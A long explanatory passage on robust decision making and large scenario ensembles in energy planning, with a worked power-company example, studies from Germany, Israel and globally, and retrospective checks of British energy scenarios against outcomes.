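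Analysts can also look for the conditions under which a plan succeeds. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, describes a test of the Sacramento region's transport plan, which had goals for mobility, fairness and greenhouse gases by 2035. The best predictors of whether a future met all the goals were the fuel efficiency of cars and how strongly driving responds to its cost and to economic growth. A transport agency can monitor these factors but can't directly control any of them. Once planners have found a scenario, they can also test other plans in it. According to the reference site Uncertain Futures, planners did this in the 2013 California Water Plan, using a scenario to evaluate other ways of supplying water to the Central Valley.

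### Plans that change course

Now that the company knows where the modules fail, it can revise the plan. It could try to make the dangerous conditions less likely, for instance by agreeing a fixed price with the manufacturer, or it could prepare for them in case they occur. An *adaptive plan* combines immediate actions with signposts to watch and changes of course prepared in advance.

Suppose the company pays 0.5 to reserve a site big enough for the large plant. If signed contracts reach 7 units while module prices are at least 1.1, it stops ordering modules and builds the large plant for 10. Cancelling the module orders costs another 1, so the total is 11.5.

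All 20 futures in the box now come in under budget. The five failures outside it remain, and the cost of the site pushes three more futures slightly over the limit. (At D = 10 and f = 0.8, for example, the cost rises from 11.6 to 12.1.) Failures fall from 24 to 8. Because a revised plan can fail where the old one succeeded, RDM tests it in every future, not only in those where the old one failed.

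In the next round, the company might also switch whenever contracts reach 8 units, whatever modules cost, which would leave only two failures. But at D = 8 and f = 0.6, it would then pay 11.5 for power that the original plan would have supplied for 7.8. This future still meets the target, but its regret score shows the loss of 3.7. The managers would have to decide whether that loss is acceptable in return for fewer failures in other futures.

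Lempert and colleagues went through similar rounds in their study of global sustainable development. They found that none of the fixed plans, such as "Stay the Course" and "Crash Effort", was robust. They then tried plans built around a near-term milestone, followed by one called "Safety Valve", and searched for the future in which Safety Valve did worst. At this stage, the computer looks for counterexamples to plans that people have come to like. Lempert and colleagues describe the whole arrangement as "a prosthesis for the imagination."

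Some adaptive plans adjust continuously. In *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, Pruyt, Auping and colleagues report a test of three Dutch retirement-age policies across a large ensemble. The policy that tied the retirement age to life expectancy did better than the other two, but it still needed support from other measures, and none of the three kept health costs sustainable.

When a plan could change course in several ways, planners can draw the options as a branching map, an approach called *adaptive pathways*. Each action on the map has a tipping point, the condition beyond which it no longer meets the target, and from there the map branches to the actions that are still open. For the modules at f = 1.1, the tipping point is a demand of about 7.6. Buying power goes over budget above a demand of 6, so the only branch from there leads to the large plant. That branch exists only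 if the company has reserved the site, so the map shows the later value of a cheap early action. Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* notes that planners can use scenario discovery to find the tipping points in one version of this approach, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways.

A signpost has to appear early enough to be useful. If the large plant takes three years to build and demand grows by one unit a year, the company has to commit when demand is 4.6, not 7.6. This is a reason to watch signed contracts, which rise before demand does. The model also assumes that the company will change course when the signpost appears. That may be optimistic, because planners at Shell had trouble getting most of the company to act on their scenarios at all.

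### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on a forecast

Lempert calls the usual order of policy analysis "predict then act". The parties first agree on a forecast, then choose the best plan for it, and finally check how much that choice depends on the forecast. RDM reverses this order in an approach called "agree on decisions". It starts from a plan, finds the conditions in which the plan fails, and looks for a better one. Its proponents claim that this lets parties who expect different futures support the same plan.

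In "Sold Out", the adaptive plan costs 3.8 less on average than the original modules, if every future in the box counts equally. In any other future (with only the first trigger in place), it costs 0.5 more. The reserved site therefore pays for itself on average if the chance of "Sold Out" is above about 12%. Engineers who put that chance at 60% and accountants who put it at 20% can both approve the site without settling who is right. If the accountants put it at 5%, they should refuse. The two groups would then still disagree, but only about whether the chance of "Sold Out" is above or below 12%.

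Differences in values are harder to handle. Lempert's example is an imaginary town on a clean lake, where a development would bring income and pollution. He runs the analysis separately for three worldviews, judges each one's preferred policy by the other two, and searches for compromises. One policy meant to win over the most environmentally minded group keeps regulation constant until the development's pollution intensity falls below a threshold. Because the residents are invented too, the example shows that the method can find a compromise but not that real opponents would accept it.

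The parties still have to agree on choices such as the equations, the ranges, the list of plans and the target. With a budget of 14 instead of 12, the original modules would fail in 13 futures instead of 24, and the search would find a different box. People who want a particular answer can argue about these choices as easily as about a forecast. But RDM lets analysts rerun everything with the other side's budget or ranges and show both results.

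### What the method costs

The two-axis method takes a few days of meetings. RDM requires those meetings too, because people have to supply the uncertainties and measures, but it also requires a working model. Building one is often too expensive for the organisations that would use it, and an existing model may be too slow. A million runs take a single processor about twelve days at one second each, but almost two years at one minute each. Analysts can divide the runs among many machines or do fewer runs, though Moallemi and colleagues note that speed can still be a problem if the model is slow or the list of uncertainties is long.

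It also takes skill to set the ranges, choose a box and explain the result to people who did not do the analysis. Pruyt and colleagues acknowledge that fully accounting for uncertainty can make an analysis harder to do and its conclusions harder to communicate. Ter Horst and colleagues note that when analysts work through the options with decision makers in the room, the search for boxes has to finish within seconds or tens of seconds.

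In Sacramento, the analysts dealt with the problem of speed by fitting a simple model to the agency's travel model and running the simple one instead. This makes a large ensemble practical, but the analysts have to check the simple model against the original, because any error in its equations will affect every run.

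## What does a large ensemble find that a small set misses?

A large ensemble is worth its cost to the power company only if it changes what the managers know about their plans. Sometimes it won't, because when the costs are simple enough, four well-placed scenarios give a plan's worst result exactly.

### When the corners are enough

The modules cost 2 + 1.2 × D × f, where D is new demand, from 0 to 10, and f is the price of equipment relative to today's, from 0.6 to 1.5. The cost rises in a straight line with either demand or price when the other is fixed. Of the other plans, the large plant always costs 10 and buying power costs 2D.

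The cost gap between any two of these plans therefore also follows a straight line in each quantity, and a straight line always reaches its highest point at one end. The analysts can start from any future, move demand to one end of its range without shrinking the gap, and then do the same with the price. This leads to a *corner*, a future in which every quantity is at one end of its range. A plan's regret is its cost gap to the cheapest plan, so its worst regret also lies at a corner.

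| New demand | Equipment price | Modules | Large plant | Buy power | Regret of modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 9.2 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The worst regret of the modules is 10, and a million more runs within these ranges could not find a worse one. (They would show how often the modules are the cheapest plan, which the corners don't.)

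Each further quantity doubles the number of corners, so two quantities have 4 and ten have 1,024. The two-axis method varies two quantities and leaves the others at their usual values, so with ten quantities its four scenarios are probably not corners. Suppose each of ten quantities can raise or lower the cost of one plan by 1 without affecting the other plans. In the four scenarios, the plan would cost at most 2 more than expected, but at its worst corner it would cost 10 more.

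In that case the company still would not need 1,024 runs. It could test each quantity separately, note which end of its range is bad, and put all the bad ends into one scenario. This shortcut can fail when the quantities interact. A high market price for power hurts the company when it is short of power and helps it when it has some to sell, so which end of the price range is bad depends on demand.

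### Failures between the corners

Real costs also change abruptly. Suppose the company buys power at 3 per unit until a bank will lend it the money for the large plant, and the bank first requires demand to reach 7 units. If the company builds, it pays 10 for the plant and 1 for power in the meantime, a total of 11. Its budget is 12.

| New demand | What the company does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Buys power | 6 |
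| 4 | Buys power | 12 |
| 5 | Buys power | 15 |
| 6 | Buys power | 18 |
| 7 | Builds the plant | 11 |
| 9 | Builds the plant | 11 |

The plan fails only at middling demand, when the company needs too much power to buy cheaply and too little to get the loan. Demand is either 2 or 9 in all four of the company's named scenarios, and the plan stays within budget in each. A fifth scenario with demand of 5 would expose the problem, but someone would have to suspect the problem to add it. Running every combination of low, middle and high values for ten quantities would take 59,049 runs.

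Analysts who don't know where to look can sample at random. If failures fill a share p of the sampled space, the chance that n independent random futures miss all of them is

chance of missing every failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

For failures that fill 1% of the space, this gives:

| Random futures | Chance of missing every failure |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

The 1% is a share of the sampled futures, not a probability of failure. A thousand runs would find about ten failures, but that is very few cases for a search algorithm to use in understanding the conditions under which failures occur.

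The comparison is also a little unfair to named scenarios, because managers don't pick them at random. Managers who know a plan's weak point need only one scenario to test it. But if they all overlook the same weak point, even twenty scenarios may miss it. Within the ranges managers set, random sampling doesn't depend on what they expect to find.

### What energy ensembles have found

Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues (2016) write in *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration* that in most climate and energy studies with only a handful of scenarios, both developers and users capture only part of the uncertainty. They wanted developers to explore many uncertainties together, users to get help understanding them, and researchers to keep evaluating whether the scenarios and the techniques behind them were improving.

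Energy modellers have been slow to adopt large ensembles because each run of a large model takes so much computing. *The benefits of exploring a large scenario space for future energy systems* (Frey, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, used a high-performance computer to produce more than 11,000 scenarios for Germany's power system in 2030. For each set of inputs, one model calculated the cheapest system and another simulated the electricity market. The researchers varied 80 inputs, including demand and the price of carbon emissions, over ranges from published studies. They scored the results on seven indicators, including total cost, greenhouse gas emissions, land use and the largest shortfall in supply.

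One study tested how many runs an ensemble needs by drawing smaller samples from a set of 3,000, a hundred times for each sample size. With 100 runs, the averages for most indicators were within 5% of those for the full set. Land use needed about 400 runs, and the largest shortfall in supply needed about 1,000. Small samples could misestimate the shortfall by as much as 30%. Most of the runs had a secure supply and a few had very large interruptions, so a small sample could easily miss the runs that mattered most.

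Many studies plan for the weather of a single past year, and this choice also mattered. With 2018 alone, which was unusually sunny in Germany, the model built much less wind and solar power than it did with 24 different years, and all seven indicators changed significantly. The resulting system might be too small for a duller year. But this finding supports varying the weather more than it supports doing 11,000 runs, since a planner with four named scenarios could run each with all 24 weather years in 96 runs.

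A large ensemble can have errors of its own. When Frey and colleagues drew the inputs from a bell-shaped distribution instead of giving every value in the range equal weight, the average cost of the system fell by about 25%, mainly because average electricity demand fell from 716 to 636 terawatt-hours. They also sampled demand separately for each point on the grid, so it could rise sharply in one district and fall sharply in the next, which they admit is only partly plausible.

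In their comparison of grid models, total cost was the only one of the seven indicators that changed significantly with finer grid detail. They estimated that 1,300 runs would take 13.7 million processor-core hours with Germany's whole high-voltage grid in full detail, against 280,000 with full detail in one state only. For the other six indicators, an analyst with a fixed computing budget would probably learn more from running extra scenarios than from modelling the grid in finer detail.

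*Scenario Space Exploration for Robust Energy Planning*, a 2026 preprint, is based on more than 4,500 runs of a national-scale, cost-minimising model of the whole energy system. The data files that IESA-Opt (also the name of the model) published with it include Latin hypercube samples of up to 4,000 runs and checks on how the results changed as the sample grew. The main finding is that shifting assumptions could push the cheapest system past a threshold, where it switched from one pattern to another instead of changing gradually. The researchers also separated technologies that belonged in the cheapest system under widely varying demand and weather from those that belonged only under certain conditions. They argue that comparing a few narratives usually hides these conditions. Two scenarios on either side of a threshold would show two different energy systems, but not how close the country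 was to the threshold.

*Large Ensemble Exploration of Global Energy Transitions Under National Emissions Pledges* (Wessel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) varied eleven factors in a global model that links energy, water, land, climate and the economy. Most factors had two settings, but population and economic growth had five, and the cost of wind and solar power had three. The study ran every combination instead of a sample, except those that didn't make sense because one setting for forests and other land required countries to keep their climate pledges. This left 5,760 combinations.

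In the ensemble, the pledges usually made electricity more expensive in 2050, but some futures with pledges had lower prices than some without them. Anyone who compared only one future of each kind would probably have concluded that pledges raise prices, without seeing this overlap. The effect also differed greatly by region. China and India had the largest increases, while in Russia, which had no stringent target for 2050, prices ended up below historical levels in 92% of the futures with pledges. Differences in investment risk between regions also affected the transition worldwide, across a wide range of other assumptions. A single scenario might have shown the same effect, but not whether it depended on that scenario's other assumptions.

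The design's 5,760 runs leave out some possible futures. Countries either meet their pledges in full or face no limit on emissions, so no run has them meeting half of their pledges. Carbon capture is also available in every run. When Wessel and colleagues tried to remove it, along with the machines that take carbon dioxide from the air, the model could not solve most of the futures with pledges, so they made the machines more expensive instead. A group of planners could easily have written a scenario called "Carbon Capture Never Works" and discussed what governments would do.

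More runs of the same model cannot fix an error in its equations. *Energy Transitions towards Sustainability*, an earlier paper on how old and new ways of generating electricity compete, proposed varying the equations as well as the numbers. It started with a small model with uncertain numbers, then added uncertainty about the model's structure, and finally used several models together.

As far as is publicly known, none of these ensembles was part of an actual planning decision. Frey and colleagues say their scenarios are not ready for policy advice, partly because the model lacked up-to-date policy targets.

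### Natural gas in Israel

An earlier RAND study, *Natural Gas and Israel's Energy Future* (Popper, Berrebi and colleagues, 2009), applied robust decision making (RDM) to a decision Israel faced about how far to switch to natural gas. In 2009 Israel was running short of generating capacity, had no grid connection to its neighbours and burned imported coal for about 70% of its electricity. Some of its natural gas came through a pipeline from Egypt.

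One study tested four strategies in 1,400 futures up to 2030, with limits on cost, emissions and land use. One strategy used the traditional method of choosing the best investments for a forecast. The other three could adapt and included energy conservation. The adaptive strategy that used the most gas met the cost limit almost as often as the strategy designed to be cheapest, and did at least as well as the others on emissions and land use.

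The more important result was about electricity demand rather than the choice of fuel. In Globes' *Rand on Israel* (2009), Popper said that almost all the scenarios in which Israel missed its objectives involved high growth in demand. If demand grew quickly and nobody restrained it, hardly any strategy worked. He suggested that raising household tariffs by 30–40% might cut demand by 22%, about the output of two large coal plants. A study with only a few scenarios could have missed the importance of demand growth if they all used the official demand forecast. But demand is an obvious choice for an axis, so a competent two-axis exercise might have found it too.

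The team then compared four ways of supplying the gas in 5,000 futures. The country could rely on its new deepwater gas fields alone, start with them and import liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship later, develop both sources at once and use the domestic gas first, or develop both at once and use the LNG first. The main objection to gas was that the supply might be cut off, so the researchers simulated a one-year shutdown of all foreign pipelines in 2025. Changing the assumed likelihood of this shutdown did not change which supply strategy they preferred. A planner who had made the shutdown one of four scenarios might well have based the whole decision on it.

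The relative cost of the two kinds of gas did change the choice. If LNG cost more than about 1.75 times as much as domestic gas (on the study's measure of basic cost), using only domestic gas was cheapest on average. Below that ratio, it was cheapest to develop both at once and draw on the domestic fields first. Starting with domestic gas and adding LNG later was almost always second best. This made it the robust plan for officials who did not know the future ratio, and the study advised Israel to prepare for an LNG terminal but not build it yet. Two scenarios, one with cheap LNG and one with expensive LNG, would probably have been enough to identify this compromise if somebody calculated regret, but they would not have shown the ratio at which the cheapest plan changed.

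Officials could still disagree with how the study scored the strategies. In RAND's *Study Funded by Nazarian Family Foundation Analyzes Risks, Benefits to Israel* (2009), Berrebi said the team had weighted energy security, cost, emissions and land use equally, and that other weights could lead to other results. Gina Cohen, who had spent years on a project to develop the Gaza Marine gas field, told Globes that the report dismissed the field in 11 words and that nobody had interviewed the people working on it. She was not a neutral critic, but her objection is fair to raise about any ensemble, because running thousands of futures doesn't show how an option would perform if the analysts never tested it.

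It is unclear whether the government acted on the study. Waldoks (2009) reported in the Jerusalem Post article *RAND study* that an informal committee of officials had contributed to the study. The infrastructure ministry called it fundamentally sound and hoped for a follow-up, and the environment ministry wanted the government to reconsider a planned coal plant, but neither response was a commitment to use the method.

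Israel did get an LNG facility soon afterwards. Saboteurs repeatedly attacked the Egyptian pipeline, and in 2012 the Egyptian supplier cancelled its contract, which had covered about 40% of Israel's needs according to the shipping news site gCaptain. A floating import terminal opened in January 2013, according to INGL's *the marine buoy project*. Bar-Eli, an Israeli journalist, reported that the cabinet had decided at the beginning of 2008 to seek bids for such a terminal, nearly two years before RAND published its study. The discovery of offshore gas then made the plan less urgent, and an explosion on the pipeline revived it. So although Israel's path resembles the advice to prepare first and build later, the government could have taken it without any ensemble.

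The studies in Germany, Israel and elsewhere show that large ensembles can lead to different conclusions, but not that they lead to better outcomes. To show that, someone would have to compare the outcomes of planners who used large ensembles with those of similar planners who did not.

### Collections of published scenarios

Analysts who can't run thousands of scenarios sometimes collect published ones instead. One database, compiled for a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, contains 414. Research teams submitted the scenarios they happened to have, and nobody designed the collection to cover a range of futures evenly, even though its size makes it look like a large ensemble.

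Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues (2022), in *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights*, call a database of scenarios from many teams an "unstructured" ensemble and warn against reading it as a statistical sample. If 80% of the scenarios include a lot of nuclear power, this may mean only that many of the teams were interested in nuclear power. Designed ensembles don't give likelihoods either, but the people who build them know which combinations they ran and why.

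A collection can mislead even when every scenario in it is sound. For example, only the more optimistic models tend to produce scenarios that meet the strictest climate targets. Suppose a moderate target costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five models, for an average of 3. A strict target costs twice as much in any model that can reach it, but only the two cheapest models can. Their costs are 2 and 4, which also average 3, so comparing the averages would make the strict target look no more expensive than the moderate one.

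Guivarch and colleagues advise analysts to vet a collection of scenarios before using it. They recommend removing scenarios with errors or outdated data, checking which models and assumptions appear too often for the study's purpose, and correcting the imbalance or at least reporting it. For the 2018 IPCC report, analysts checked, among other things, whether each scenario had realistic emissions for 2010. Vetting can be risky because a scenario that looks inappropriate may be the rare and dangerous one most needed to test a plan. After vetting, analysts can either study the whole ensemble or select a few scenarios from it.

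### Choosing a few from many

A defender of small sets can accept all of this and reply that the four scenarios were badly chosen. The worst future for the modules combines the highest demand with the highest equipment price, and a manager could have guessed that without running a model. Even in the German study, 100 runs were enough for most of the averages. Planners may need better ways to choose a few scenarios more than they need thousands of runs.

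Several such methods exist. Analysts can choose scenarios whose assumptions differ as much as possible, for example by starting with one future and repeatedly adding the future that is farthest from all those already chosen. Researchers have used this approach to find gaps in existing sets of scenarios for Switzerland's electricity supply. The power company can try it on the five futures from its small Latin hypercube sample, with both ranges rescaled to the same length:

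| Future | New demand | Equipment price | Cost of modules | Order chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 3.6 | First |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.47 | 7.1 | Third |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 6.3 | – |
| 4 | 7.6 | 1.22 | 13.1 | – |
| 5 | 9.2 | 0.83 | 11.2 | Second |

The three chosen futures are well spread out, but they don't include future 4, the only one in which the modules go over the budget of 12. The company would have chosen future 4 if it had started with future 3. The procedure selects futures by their assumptions alone, so whether the set includes one that goes over budget is partly luck.

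The company could instead choose futures by their results. It could take the futures with the most extreme costs, use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which the plan fails, or group futures with similar results into clusters and take one from each. All of these methods would work better here, but the company can use them only after running the plans in every future. A small set chosen this way therefore summarizes a large ensemble and cannot replace it. Of the approaches here, only choosing for varied assumptions saves computing, because the analysts can do it before running the model.

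Planners can also check whether the parts of each scenario fit together. In *cross-impact balance analysis*, experts judge how each part of a scenario would affect the others, such as whether high growth makes strict climate policy more or less likely. Researchers applied this method to the four storylines that the IPCC had highlighted in an earlier report on emissions. They found that some were much more consistent than others, and that the report had underrepresented some highly consistent scenarios that mattered for policy. Experts who choose a set by discussion may therefore miss important scenarios, although the check also depends on expert judgement and could reject a future in which the usual relationships no longer hold.

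Guivarch and colleagues think that selecting scenarios systematically makes the choice easier for others to check, but they see risks in it. Looking for variety can favour outliers, and nobody has yet worked out systematically how much plausibility a set loses as it becomes more varied. A short list may also make readers overconfident by hiding how much uncertainty the ensemble showed. The power company could reduce that risk by telling its managers that "Sold Out", the scenario with high demand and expensive equipment, covers 19 of the 24 futures in which the modules went over budget, and by showing them the other five.

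## Did past energy scenarios contain what happened?

After a few decades, researchers can check whether the outcome fell inside the range that a set of scenarios covered, although they can't mark the set right or wrong as they would a forecast. They have made this check for Britain, whose government published its first national study of energy futures in 1978.

### Twelve British exercises

In *Energy scenario choices* (2016), Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues reviewed twelve British scenario exercises from 1978 to 2002. They asked whether the actual outcome fell within the range of each set, and whether someone who knew that outcome would vary the same factors when writing scenarios for the same years. A set can pass the first test but fail the second. For example, a scenario in which people save energy at home may match actual total demand even if the real savings came from steelworks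 closing.

Seven of the exercises gave enough detail to compare primary energy demand, which counts all the energy a country uses, including what power stations lose as heat.

| Exercise | What the scenarios varied | Comparison with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Government Green Paper, 1978 | Nothing (one forecast) | Demand far too high |
| International Institute for Environment and Development, 1979 | Economic growth, with energy saving throughout | Low demand, but too much coal and too little gas |
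| Friends of the Earth, about 1979 | How far society cuts its energy use | Closer to actual demand than the government's 1979 forecast |
| Updated Green Paper, 1979 | Economic growth of 2% or 3% | Narrow range, further from actual demand than Friends of the Earth |
| Birmingham Energy Model, 1982 | Demand, and whether Britain had nuclear power | Widest range, and the only early run to anticipate the role of gas |
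| Department of Trade and Industry, 1995 | Three growth rates and two oil prices | Outcome outside the range |
| Department of Trade and Industry, 2000 | The same factors with newer numbers | Outcome outside the range |

The 1978 Green Paper assumed 2% growth and rising energy prices, and claimed that its one forecast covered "a wide range of possible futures." The International Institute for Environment and Development replied with a model of more than 400 uses of energy, and argued that Britain could have 50 years of growth and still use less primary energy. Friends of the Earth went further and described a "conserver society". The government took account of these critics in its 1979 update, but covered a much narrower range than the critics had.

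The Department of Trade and Industry expected its six scenarios of 1995 to "encompass the likely range of possible outturns." They combined economic growth of 1.75%, 2.25% or 2.75% a year with an oil price of $10 or $20 a barrel, and none included a recession.

Together, the seven exercises covered the actual path of total demand, partly because some of them were so extreme. They covered its causes less well. The scenarios of the 1970s and 1980s had fairly high growth even in their low cases, and all of them had high oil prices, but actual growth and prices both rose and fell.

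The other five exercises are harder to score. One from 1994 had 18 scenarios but reported results only for renewable electricity. A Royal Commission report of 2000 used four scenarios to show what a 60% cut in carbon emissions would require, without giving a full energy mix for any of them. (Trutnevyte and colleagues say they don't mean to criticise these teams, because scenario methods were still new.)

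### Scenarios followed the debates of their day

Each team mostly varied the factors that had caused worry in the previous few years. After the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, teams varied growth, energy saving and fuel prices. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they began to include scenarios without nuclear power. European limits on air pollution from coal plants drew attention to renewables in the 1990s, and after 1997 every exercise referred to climate change.

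With hindsight, other changes mattered more. In the 1980s and 1990s Britain privatised its electricity and gas industries and opened them to competition, while much of its heavy industry closed or moved abroad. Trutnevyte and colleagues found that no scenario exercise of the time considered the new market, and that the scenarios barely mentioned industrial decline. The first set of scenarios to use governance as an axis came from the government's 2002 Energy Review, long after privatisation.

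The criticism about privatisation is a little unfair. Five of the twelve exercises date from 1982 or earlier, before the Energy Act of 1983 began privatisation. The next one in the review is from 1994, three years after the government finished privatising the electricity sector. Hardly any of the exercises therefore date from the years when a scenario about privatisation would have been most useful.

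It is harder to excuse what the early scenarios said about gas. In the 1990s companies built so many gas-fired power stations that people called it the "dash for gas". Analysts had known about the technology for years, but most of them agreed that gas was too valuable to burn for electricity. Trutnevyte and colleagues call this an "unexpected known". (European law had also restricted gas in power stations since 1975, and the restriction ended only in 1991.)

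The Birmingham team found the potential of gas almost by accident, when it ran its model without nuclear power. Britain never gave up nuclear power, so the scenario did not come true. Companies turned to gas for other reasons, including air pollution rules and the new market. But anyone planning gas pipelines in 1982 could have learned from that run.

### More than 80 scenarios from the 2000s

Gharde, Larkin and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for the next decade in *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*. They work at the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research centre that published scenarios in 2005 and 2006. They compared those scenarios, and over 80 by other teams, with Britain's energy system in 2022.

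The measure was final energy demand, which counts energy as customers receive it. It fell from 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2002 to 116 million in 2022. Only one scenario, Tyndall's "Red", came close to 116 million. Many others also had demand falling, but most of the scenarios stayed well above that level, and some had demand rising above its 2002 level.

To estimate each scenario's demand in 2022, the team drew a straight line from its starting year to 2050:

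demand in 2022 = starting demand + (demand in 2050 − starting demand) × (years from start to 2022 ÷ years from start to 2050)

A scenario in which demand falls in a straight line from 147 in 2002 to 116 in 2022 would reach about 73 in 2050, half the 2002 level. *Decarbonising the UK* (Clery, Gharde and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tyndall's own scenarios ranged from halving demand to doubling it, so "Red" was presumably the one that halved it.

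The straight line can also make an accurate scenario look wrong. Suppose a scenario has Britain insulating its homes quickly, so that demand falls to 116, the actual figure, by 2022 and stays there until 2050. The formula gives 134 for 2022, so the comparison would count the scenario as a miss.

The team also had to adjust for differences in how scenarios treated aviation and shipping, and could include only scenarios with usable figures. Better energy efficiency played a key part in the fall in demand, but some of the fall had little to do with energy policy. Economic growth was weaker than the scenarios assumed, some factories moved abroad, and Covid-19 reduced demand. With a better method, the scenarios would probably still show too much demand overall, but the count of one might change.

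The scenarios also missed much of the change in electricity supply. Every scenario reviewed had either coal or coal with carbon capture in 2022, though in slides with the same title, Gharde, Larkin and colleagues say "almost all" did. Carbon capture means trapping the carbon dioxide from a chimney and storing it underground. Including some coal was correct, since Britain's last coal-fired power station closed only in late 2024. But most scenarios also had carbon capture working at scale by 2022, when Britain's power stations had none. Renewables grew more than tenfold in twenty years, more than in most scenarios.

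Tyndall's own scenarios also did not contain what happened. All of them still had coal in 2050, and all had electricity supplying at least 55% of household energy by 2022. The actual share rose from 22% to 24%.

In February 2026, Gharde, Mander and colleagues asked ten British energy and climate researchers why the scenarios had differed so much from the outcome (*Decarbonising the UK Revisited*, 2026). Several said that the priorities of the government departments that commissioned early studies had limited what modellers explored. For example, no scenario reduced energy use through a substantially smaller economy.

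The participants disagreed about carbon capture. A climate-policy researcher argued that it had mainly served to delay regulation. An energy modeller thought it had been reasonable to expect success, because oil companies had used the technology for years and it was "basically just pipes and compressors." The modeller called current projections for removing carbon dioxide from the air "totally fantastical."

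Gharde and colleagues argue that if the scenario teams had only been uncertain, their errors would have gone in both directions. Instead, the scenarios were consistently too optimistic about technologies that suited the existing energy industry. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because eighty scenarios that share models and cost estimates can all repeat the same mistake. Offshore wind also suited existing industry, as the workshop report acknowledges, but it grew quickly even where scenarios had left it out. The workshop participants were also explaining the results with hindsight, just after the team had presented them.

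Some people at a 2025 conference session drew nearly the opposite lesson. They argued that the growth of renewables showed the value of optimism about technology, according to a summary by Clery and colleagues.

### Did Britain take the cheapest path?

Many energy models choose one path out of all the possible ones by finding the cheapest. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, tested this approach on Britain's electricity system from 1990 to 2014. The test worked as follows:

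1. Give the model the actual demand and, as far as records allow, the actual costs, so that poor forecasts cannot explain the result.
2. Find the cheapest way to meet that demand over the whole period.
3. Use the same figures to work out the cost of what Britain actually built.
4. Compare the two costs.

extra cost = (cost of actual path − cost of cheapest path) ÷ cost of cheapest path

Trutnevyte repeated the comparison 500 times with varied costs, demand and technology data, at each of two discount rates, which set how much less a future cost counts than a present one. The actual path cost 13–23% more than the cheapest one at a rate of 3.5% a year, and 9–17% more at 8%. For the years up to 2004 alone, the gap was usually about 5%.

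These figures do not measure how much money Britain wasted. The model had perfect foresight. It built fewer gas-fired stations in the early 1990s because gas prices would rise after 2000, and it stopped adding capacity before demand fell after 2008. It also had no climate policy, so it left out the more expensive renewables that Britain chose to pay for. Some of the real spending on gas was deliberate too, because the regulator wanted new companies to compete with the big generators and it let regional suppliers pass the cost on to customers.

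Cost was still a rough guide to what happened, but power systems with similar costs can be very different. When Trutnevyte allowed paths costing up to 23% more than the cheapest, the capacity of several sources, including coal, gas and nuclear, varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of a little over one gigawatt. One path relied mostly on coal, another had a second dash for gas, and several included wind farms. A planner who saw only the cheapest path would not have known that these alternatives cost little more.

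### Would more runs have helped?

As far as the two reviews show, none of these exercises used a large ensemble, so the British record cannot show directly how thousands of runs would have done. It does show what the small sets missed, and more runs would have fixed only some of those omissions.

A set of scenarios can fail to include the outcome because a range was too narrow, nobody tried a certain combination, or the model left out a cause. The power company could make all three errors when it tests its plan to build small modules.

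Suppose the company's analysts let equipment prices rise to at most 1.5 times today's level, and the actual price reaches twice today's level. No number of runs would include that future unless the analysts widened the range. If they extend it to 2 in the earlier grid of 100 futures, the grid grows to 150 futures, and the modules go over budget in 53 of them, or 35%, instead of 24%. Some of the new failures occur at a demand of 5, where the modules had always stayed within budget. The adaptive plan would not prevent these, because it switches to the large plant only when demand reaches 7.

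If the company has tested high demand only at today's prices, and high prices only with low demand, it has not tested high demand with high prices. It would miss "Sold Out", the scenario in which the modules most often go over budget. Sampling would find this combination because both values were already in range.

A missing cause is harder to deal with. Suppose a new law lets data-centre firms build their own power stations and sell power to the company's customers. The company's formulas don't include rival suppliers, so more runs could not add one. The ensemble might still cover part of the effect, because the company would lose demand and some of the runs already have low demand. That could be enough to test the plan, but the company would not know to watch for the law as a signpost.

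The British misses can be sorted the same way. Neither review does this, so the answers here are inferences from what the teams varied.

| What the scenarios missed | Main error | Would more runs have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand outside the government's ranges of 1995 and 2000 | Range too narrow | Only with a wider range of growth, including recessions |
| The dash for gas | Combination not tried | Yes, if the runs had included futures without nuclear power |
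| Final energy demand of 116 in 2022 | Range too narrow, and perhaps a combination not tried | Possibly, with weak growth and strong efficiency together |
| No carbon capture in power stations by 2022 | Range too narrow | Only if it could arrive late or never |
| Tenfold growth in renewables | Range too narrow | Only with lower costs or stronger policy |
| Privatisation and competition | Cause absent from the model | No |

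The dash for gas is the only fairly clear case for sampling, and even there someone had to make nuclear power optional. Avoiding most of the other misses would have required wider ranges. A large ensemble built in 1995 around the government's three growth rates would probably have covered the wrong range in much more detail.

### The modellers' reply

Exploratory modellers accept that an ensemble leaves out whatever its model leaves out. To reduce this problem, they can use more than one model, examine paths that are nearly the cheapest, or deliberately include extremes. Trutnevyte recommends all three, but concedes that exploring nearly cheapest paths with varied inputs is "not an answer to all structural assumptions."

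Using several models helps most when they make different mistakes. If each of seven models had an independent 50% chance of leaving out an important cause, the chance that all seven left it out would be less than 1%. But if the modellers share an assumption, using seven models may be no better than using one.

The British evidence is mixed. The combined range of the seven early and later exercises included actual total demand, while the two sets from the Department of Trade and Industry did not. But no team anticipated privatisation, and nearly all of the many teams in the 2000s overestimated energy demand. Trutnevyte and colleagues recommend using scenarios from several organisations, but warn that teams can narrow their range when they respond to each other, as the government did in 1979.

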